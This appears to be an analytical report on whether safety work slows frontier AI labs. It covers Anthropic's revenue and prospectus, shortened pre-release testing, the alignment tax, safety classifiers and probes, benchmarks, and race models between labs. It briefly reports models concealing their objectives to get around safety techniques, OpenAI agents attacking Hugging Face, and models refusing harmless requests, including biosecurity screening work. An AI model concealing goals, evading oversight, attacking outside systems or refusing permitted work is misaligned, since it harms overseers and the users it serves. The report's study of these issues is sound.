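Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains". It also reports there that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which helps explain why a slowdown would matter to shareholders. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so the recent models earned more than $13.6 billion, or over $1 billion a week.

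Few other products become outdated as quickly as AI models. An AI lab has to replace most of what it sells about twice a year, while a carmaker can sell much the same car for several years. If a replacement is late, the lab has to keep selling a model that rivals may already have beaten.

The figure does not mean that Anthropic loses a billion dollars for every week of delay. When a lab releases a better model at a similar price, most customers switch to it. Their spending then counts as revenue from the new model, even if they would have kept paying for the old one. A better estimate uses revenue growth, which had been 45% in a quarter. If growth continued at that rate and a delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue at any moment would be about 16% lower, or about $2.7 billion on a quarter of $17 billion. The real loss could be smaller, since new models are only one cause of growth,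 or larger if customers leave for a competitor and don't come back.

The third quarter suggests that customers respond to how a lab's models compare with others. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth to a period when people disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Other possible causes include complaints about how long Anthropic kept customers' data and a seasonal dip in use, so it isn't possible to say how much revenue the weaker models cost. But if being slightly behind for a few months contributed to the slowdown, a delay is most expensive when a rival has a strong model ready to release.

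Lost sales slow capability progress only if they leave the lab with less money for research. Anthropic's finances are much stronger than they were in 2022. Mowshowitz finds in the prospectus that it had $131 billion on hand, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the proceeds of its stock market listing at $81 billion. Losing $2.7 billion in a quarter would not force a company with that much money to stop a training run. But its computing commitments are several times larger than its cash, so it needs sales to keep growing over the next few years. Anthropic can afford a single delay, but repeated delays could eventually reduce the number of chips it can buy.

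Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI, and describes this as the company's central business plan. On that reading, a delay to one model would also slow work on the next. Anthropic also warns investors that the laws it supports could change how it develops models and when it releases them, "or otherwise slow our growth" (quoted in Lansing, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, 2026).

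The 80% figure is stronger evidence than the risk warning. It describes sales that had already happened, and the company could face legal trouble for misstating it, while a company loses little by including a risk warning. The prospectus therefore gives investors good reason to believe that Anthropic depends on new models, but much less evidence of how far safety measures delay those models.

### Labs have shortened their tests

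Testing before release has sometimes become much shorter, which suggests that it does not hold labs back for long. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

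OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That is plausible, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. If automation explained the whole reduction, oversight would take less time without being weaker. But a standard set of questions is best at finding known problems. The tester's account of GPT-4 suggests that some problems appear only after people have spent weeks trying different approaches, so a lab that allows a few days for testing will miss them.

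A company has little reason to shorten tests that don't slow it down, so OpenAI's managers presumably thought that longer tests would delay something valuable. The reports are therefore consistent with the premise that oversight takes time, even though they show a lab giving it less time. They also make it harder to blame testing for slow progress, because a lab under pressure can test less unless someone outside the lab objects.

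Testing may again take more work as models improve. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus says that the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". To be as sure about such a model as it was about earlier ones, a lab will have to spend more of its researchers' time on longer testing or on inventing better tests.

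### What a lab gets back

The premise that nothing makes up for the loss is the weakest of the three. Too little control also delays work, as when OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A precaution that adds three days to each training run saves time overall if it prevents a two-week stop at least once in every four runs. If it prevented only one such stop in ten runs, speed alone would not justify it.

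A serious fault could delay a lab by far more than two weeks. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, and Nolan quotes the company's warning that misaligned behaviour inside the lab could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". Staff might then have to check or repeat months of work. No one has reported this happening on a large scale, so it is hard to know how many days of precaution the danger justifies. The benefit is also easy to overlook, because nobody sees the incidents that precautions prevent.

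A lab can also use the delay to prepare a better training run. In CFR's interview, Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, six weeks of improvements in methods let the same budget achieve about 17% more, so a run that starts in January should produce a stronger model than one started in November. But the lab doesn't recover the whole six weeks, because without the delay it could have trained the November model, learned from it, and applied the new methods to the next one.

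Better security can protect a lab's lead, though it does not speed up the lab's research. If thieves copied the weights of Anthropic's next model, a rival could catch up without doing the research. Six weeks spent preventing this could protect a lead of many months. Those weeks are a loss when judged by how fast the lab improves, but may be a gain when judged by its position against Chinese competitors.

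The main benefit Amodei sees in slowing down is safety. In his September essay, he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do behave in ways worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He treats slower progress as a real drawback, but one that the added safety justifies.

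Because of these returns, the argument that oversight slows a lab is not conclusive. A short precaution that prevents a likely accident can save more time than it takes. It is much harder to see how a lab could recover all the time lost to a planned six-week delay that no accident prompted, and Anthropic has not suggested that it will.

### A cautious lab at the frontier

Anthropic's success looks like evidence that caution does not take up a large share of a lab's time, staff and computing power. If it did, Anthropic should have fallen behind. It has talked about safety more than its main competitors since it began, and it still became one of the developers of the strongest models. In the 2025 interview, Amodei called the years since the founders left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI.

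The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of caution, because the two labs differed in other ways too. Amodei had helped to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he and his co-founders were among the first to recognise that AI improves predictably with more data and computing power. They took that knowledge with them. A group with that advantage could devote substantial resources to safety and still overtake labs that devoted none.

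The timing of Anthropic's delays weakens the objection further. Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude and its restrictions on Mythos Preview limited sales, but its own researchers could still use the models. Its six-week delay to a training run came only in November 2026, when it was already at the frontier. That delay can't have slowed its rise, so the rise is very weak evidence of how much such delays slow a lab.

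Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a near-term sacrifice and sometimes does not. A lab that is cautious mainly when the burden is easy to bear will make caution look less burdensome than it is. Looking only at today's leading labs also leaves out any cautious labs that ran out of money or never got started.

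Anthropic's record shows that a lab can take safety as seriously as Anthropic has and still compete. But Amodei writes that the company has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. He has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. Still, Anthropic needed to move more than 100 people away from building models to meet its own standard, so the work did take resources from development.

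## What safety work does to a model's abilities

Oversight could also slow a lab by making its models less capable. If a model loses some of its intelligence when it learns to refuse dangerous requests, a careful lab would fall behind even if safety work took no staff or calendar time. Researchers have found that some models lost about half their accuracy during safety training while others improved, depending on what the training involved.

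### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is whatever a lab gives up to make a model safer than it would otherwise be. The term covers money and time as well as ability, but the loss of ability has an exact definition. If A is the score on a stated test, the tax is

A(model without safety training) − A(model with safety training),

where both models cost the same to train. A negative result means that safety training raised the score.

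Most studies use a simpler measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, subtracts a model's score after safety training from its score before. If a model scores 70 before and 68 after, the tax is 2 points. But if spending the same computing power on extra mathematics training would have raised the score to 71, the tax at equal computing power is 3 points. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, also fixes the level of safety the model must reach, since a lab can always shrink the tax by settling for a less safe model.

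Safety work can also have two drawbacks that test scores may miss. It can require extra computing power each time someone uses the model, for example to run a filter, and it can make the model refuse harmless requests that it could have answered. Of the three drawbacks, loss of ability matters most for how fast a lab can build its next model, because the lab can switch off a filter for its own researchers but can't easily restore an ability that training has damaged.

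### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI encountered the alignment tax when it turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user gave it, into a model that followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, known as RLHF. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, it trained the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

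The training made the model worse at several standard tests. These are the scores of the largest version, with 175 billion weights, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF mixed with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
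| Common-sense completion (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing more of the original text prediction into the new training. This roughly doubled the training time of the reinforcement learning stage, but that stage still used less than 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's pre-training. Another 2% of pre-training would hardly have changed GPT-3's scores, so this is close to a comparison of models trained with equal computing power.

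Meanwhile the model became far more useful. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original with 175 billion. On tasks that required it to stick to a supplied text, its rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Question answering and classification, which many of the standard tests measure, accounted for only about 18% of customers' requests, so small losses there mattered little to customers.

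OpenAI then based its main product, ChatGPT, on a method from its alignment team. According to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same three steps, and labs still use human ratings in post-training.

InstructGPT is weaker evidence about how teaching a model to refuse affects its abilities. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in the training data, and the model followed some harmful instructions. When a prompt asked for toxic text, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The results show that RLHF makes a model more useful by teaching it to do what people ask, which is only part of what makes it safe.

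A model's size may also matter. Canale cites experiments in which RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion weights but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Yet the largest InstructGPT lost accuracy until OpenAI changed the method, so size alone doesn't prevent such losses.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have shown much larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open model called s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed thought in one set of examples and a long chain of reasoning in the other.

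| Version of the model | Average accuracy in mathematics and science | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model almost harmless, but worse at these tests than before it had learned to reason. Training on the reasoned refusals preserved most of its accuracy, but it still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the safety test questions. Huang and colleagues found similar losses in two other models. One of them lost 8 points of accuracy on a science test after training on the reasoned refusals and became no safer.

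Capability training also damaged safety. Harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4% after the model was trained to reason. A lab that starts with a fairly safe model may therefore have to repeat its safety work after each round of capability training.

These losses are probably larger than those a frontier lab would face. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips and included no mathematics or science, so nothing in it rewarded the model for continuing to reason well. A model trained on a thousand short chains of reasoning in a row may simply learn to reason less.

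Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to avoid this by mixing safety examples with problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. At each step they calculated two adjustments to the weights: g_s, which improves safety, and g_r, which improves reasoning. If the two conflicted, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ was negative, they replaced g_s with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

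This removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. For small steps, what remains should improve safety without harming reasoning.

The average safety score of a model with 7 billion weights rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its general ability score fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. The general ability score of a model with 14 billion weights rose slightly, from 73.4 to 73.8. Some losses don't show in the averages. For example, the smaller model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The models also had extra training in mathematics and coding, which might have raised their scores further without the safety examples, so the safety examples could have reduced ability more than these figures suggest.

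Other researchers freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews this remedy and others. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies still left a slight loss of ability. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume a loss is unavoidable.

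Training a model to resist attacks may take a smaller share of a lab's computing power as models grow. Canale reanalysed data on open models and found that the computing power needed to bring attackers' success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the size of the model. A model ten times as large would therefore need only about four times as much. Canale could not determine whether the same is true of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and makes no claim about frontier models.

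### Needless refusals

Sun and colleagues' method preserved ability much better than willingness to help. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of a set of harmless requests before safety training and 47.7% after it. When the training included examples of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the model refused 22.3%. The test requests were meant to provoke needless refusals, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. A mathematics test would not detect these refusals. The published ability scores appear to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores listed with them are identical to that version's.

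Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. It found that three tests of refusing harmful requests lay at one end of a single scale of strictness, and a test of answering harmless ones lay at the other. A lab that only makes its model stricter therefore also makes it refuse more harmless requests.

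A model that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests can avoid part of this trade-off. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models refused to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many of the toxins, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Even refusing the toxins was unhelpful, because the screening was itself safety work, and a biosecurity team needs a model that will examine dangerous sequences and flag them.

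### The running cost of safety classifiers

A lab can also filter what goes into and comes out of a model instead of changing the model. Anthropic's classifiers are separate models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and they block help with making weapons such as nerve agents. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version raised the computing power needed to run Claude by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

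The extra computing power is a serious drawback for a lab that is short of chips. With the same number of chips for customers, a lab that needs 23.7% more computing power per request can answer only about 81% as many requests.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company reduced the figure to about 1%. Staff first replaced the separate filters for questions and answers with one that reads both together. This more than halved successful attacks but used 50% more computing power. They then added a first check that passes only suspicious conversations to a more powerful filter. This check is a probe, a simple calculation on signals the model already produces internally as it writes, so it needs almost no extra computing power. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this two-stage arrangement to 2001 research on finding objects in images.

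In a month of use, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness. All these figures come from Anthropic. It measured refusals and compute use on different Claude models, but the difference between models is unlikely to explain such a large fall in compute use. Filters also don't change the model's weights, so researchers inside the lab can keep using its full abilities.

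### How safety work can add ability

Some safety work makes models more reliable, which could let users hand over longer tasks. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

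InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, so alignment training can substantially reduce errors. It is plausible that users give longer tasks to a model that makes fewer errors, but Ouyang and colleagues did not measure this, so it remains an inference. Real work also differs from the formula, because a model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake.

Interpretability research has already had one practical benefit. Anthropic's classifiers use probes that build on it and take little compute. Supporters also hope it will help labs find faults in a model's training, such as a habit of pleasing graders instead of solving problems, before they waste weeks on a bad run. To show that this saves time, a lab would have to compare similar training runs with and without interpretability tools.

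Safety work could also prevent forced stops like OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many it prevents.

### The objection that safety research speeds up AI

If safety work makes AI more useful, it may also bring dangerous AI closer. The post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that people who fear advanced AI should require overwhelming evidence before advancing its capabilities for the sake of alignment. It warns that small early gains compound, and that many researchers who each consider their own contribution negligible can together advance capabilities substantially.

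Much of the post is a reply to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Christiano thinks RLHF had little commercial importance when he wrote, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thinks others would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. He expects safety researchers to contribute only a small part of total progress, since they are few and aren't trying to speed it up. He argues that if they avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change.

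The InstructGPT results partly contradict him. Imitation greatly improved the contractors' ratings, but reinforcement learning improved them significantly further. It is harder to tell whether others would soon have found the method.

The argument from compounding is weaker than it sounds. One commenter points out that, under exponential growth, an advance makes every later level of capability arrive earlier by the same amount, which is the time the rest of the field would have needed to make that advance. If capability doubles every four months, a discovery that raises it by 5% saves about nine days, and ten years later the field is still nine days ahead of where it would have been. This holds even for faster-than-exponential growth, as long as the pace depends only on the level already reached. The lead is shorter still if someone else would soon have made the same discovery.

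The effect can grow, however, if a discovery attracts money that would otherwise have stayed out of AI. RLHF may have done this through ChatGPT, whose success was followed by an investment boom. If so, how much RLHF sped up the field depends on how long a comparable product would have taken to appear without it. The objection is therefore strongest against safety research that improves a product people want to buy, and weak against work such as a filter for weapons instructions, which doesn't make the underlying model more capable.

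### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

It can be hard to tell whether a piece of research made models safer or just more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied this with 26 chat models. They combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each model, weighting the benchmarks so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores meaning safer behaviour. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

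| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting human-written attacks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

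The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three safety tests in the table were at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They call it "safetywashing" to present general improvements as progress on safety.

The study compared different models, so a high correlation between safety scores and capability does not show that safety training leaves a model's other abilities intact. Measuring that loss, called the alignment tax, requires comparing versions of one model with and without safety training. A lab's new model may do better on TruthfulQA simply because it is more capable. The negative correlations suggest that some safety problems get worse as models improve, so labs can't rely on greater capability to solve them. Some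 safety work also reduces ability on purpose, such as removing knowledge of biological weapons from a model.

Later studies support the warning about benchmarks but show that the correlations can depend on how a benchmark is scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, models had to identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge when recognising safe and unsafe records counted equally, but only 0.16 when just recognising safe records counted. A model that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models tested on the benchmark's main score.

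Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between two safety tests in their first seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they had 18 models (+0.02). Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is not much larger, so their weaker correlations may be unreliable too.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that tests of the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one widely used bias test correlated more closely with reasoning scores than with scores on other bias tests. That test is often the only one for which companies publish a bias result with a new model.

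### Where the trade-off is real

A lab trades some capability for safety when it trains a model to refuse requests or removes dangerous knowledge from it. With careful training, teaching a model to refuse mainly causes needless refusals rather than weaker reasoning. Good filters cost little to run. Training a model to follow instructions and invent fewer facts makes it more useful. Testing and interpretability research take staff and chips but need not change the model.

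Customers bear most of the remaining loss in ability, because a lab can give its own researchers a version with fewer restrictions. Any loss of ability from safety training is therefore unlikely to slow research much. If a careful lab falls behind, delayed training runs and the transfer of experienced staff are more likely causes.

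## Competition between labs and rules that bind them all

When one lab slows down, how much the field slows depends on how its rivals respond. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding back its first Claude model. Rivals may even speed up, because they can win the delayed lab's customers and buy chips it would have bought. But a delay can also ease the pressure on rivals, so that they test for longer or spend more on safety. Economists and safety researchers have built mathematical models to predict when each response will occur.

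### A race between two labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which n labs compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each lab has a capability c, which depends partly on luck, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score is c − s, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

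A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between labs. At e = 1, a lab thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Labs' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety.

Suppose two labs compete, with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable it or the other is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. But if one lab cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other lab then has a reason to cut its own precautions.

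The labs stop cutting when the gain from a further cut equals the loss. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a lab's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the gain is εse/µ. The loss is the extra risk in the cases where the lab would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

s = µ/(en).

With two labs and the values above, s is 1/2. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each lab expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what each would get if both took full precautions.

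Five labs would take even fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster would be 80%. With two labs, the chance rises from 50% to 67% if each knows its own capability, or if both know each other's, because labs take more risks when they know they are weak or that the contest is close. Two labs with an enmity of only 0.5 would take full precautions.

Under the same equations, if one of the two labs irrevocably committed itself to full precautions, its rival would win with probability 1 − s²/2. The rival would therefore choose the s that maximises s(1 − s²/2), about 0.82. It would be more careful than before because it would no longer need to take such large risks to win. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to about 12%. The careful lab would win only a third of the time, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.33 because disasters would be rarer. This works only if the rival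 believes the commitment, which it has reason to doubt because the careful lab would later gain by breaking it.

### What drives the pressure to race

Labs may hurry because they want their profits sooner, because other people bear most of the danger they create, or because they want to beat their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives in a model of three labs. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Going more slowly reduces the danger by giving safety researchers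 more time to learn.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers H by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. In the main example, N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, so the threshold is about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience for profits, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. A rule that bound all the labs equally would lower the threshold to 0.25%, since some lab would win the prize however fast they all moved.

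| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

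None of these figures is estimated from labs' actual behaviour. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would use half their computing power for research. The other two motives could not explain such a fast race, so Gan attributed the rest to the contest.

How much the contest contributes to the risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared-hazard problem closes only 39%. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, these shares are 69% and 20%. The common rule reduces risk in both versions, so the direction of the result is more robust than the shares. Labs in the model earn nothing from customers along the way, so the 69 months are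 not a forecast of what real companies would accept.

Complete openness would slow the labs as much as the common rule does. If every lab published each finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the whole danger its research added. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and incompletely, and that foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

### How rivals respond to one lab's restraint

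Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that commitments can help. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, they model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They explain in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

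Gan finds a weaker response when one of the three labs cuts its research on its own to the level a common rule would set. The other two reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point drop is 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve.

A smaller act of restraint could even make rivals speed up. When N labs start out level, one lab's restraint slows its rivals only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the amount each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With two labs, this condition is always met. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that amount, and with four, more than eight times. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to slow its rivals when there are few labs and the prize is very large.

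Labs can also react to one another as the race goes on, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for this. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate g. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only while the stronger model is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ, the average level of danger in a race:

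- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can still keep pace with safety, but racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a danger level of 0.9, two firms that start level would both earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing, but neither can bring this about alone. In one example, a firm with a small lead would earn 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing if its rival never slowed down, so it races. If it expected the rival to slow down after catching up, it would wait. In the middle range, then, whether firms race depends on what they expect each other to do.

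Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If g is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can cooperate at much lower levels of danger. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, restraint can last only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Real labs have such delays. Anthropic, for example, has internal models it hasn't released. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that can't easily see whether a rival has stopped. When the danger is high, each would stop if the other did, so they end up in a war of attrition.

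In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater danger makes firms more careful, but Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In a simplified version of the argument, a rival will deploy a dangerous system whatever a lab does, and with probability p this causes a disaster in which every lab loses D. The lab expects to lose pD whether it races or waits, so its choice depends only on the prize, and a worse disaster doesn't deter it from racing.

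The two results differ because pausing can reduce the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's. Fudenberg and Koh's leading firm decides how far the best AI model gets ahead of safety. Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating, so a lab can't prevent the disaster by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits a lab with a clear lead, and Tan's better fits a lab with several equally strong rivals. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Tan's assumption often fits them better, although public agreements could change what they expect of each other.

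### More labs and more computing power

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same resources are split among more firms, more of those resources shift from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects that reaching its goal will do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago article that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

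In this model, extra resources always speed up AI's arrival, but they make the race riskier only when there are many firms. When there are few, each can use some of its extra resources for safety.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) had earlier studied how the price of computing power affects such a race in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). Its performance is p = B·X_p^β, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ). A and B measure how productive its spending is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' performance.

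If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). The odds fall by 29% when θ is 2 and rise by 19% when θ is 0.5. More expensive chips therefore make a race between identical labs safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 here. Jensen and colleagues took the general form of these equations from research on how AI performance grows with computing power. But they chose the values themselves, so their results don't show whether expensive chips make the real race safer.

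The results on subsidies matter more for the dispute about reputation. A very large subsidy to a single lab makes disaster very unlikely, because that lab can win easily and still put plenty of computing power into safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely. Subsidising a lab usually helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often makes disaster more likely if it is only somewhat more so.

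A lab that raises money because people trust it is in much the same position as a subsidized lab. If Jensen and colleagues are right, the money makes the field safer only if the lab is far more careful than its rivals or gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about them.

### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, resembled the commitments that slow rivals in some of these models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its AI models reached the next level of danger. This commitment didn't depend on what other labs did.

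Anthropic withdrew it in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally", for the same reason as in the racing models. If one developer paused while others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

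An appendix lists what Anthropic still promises:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
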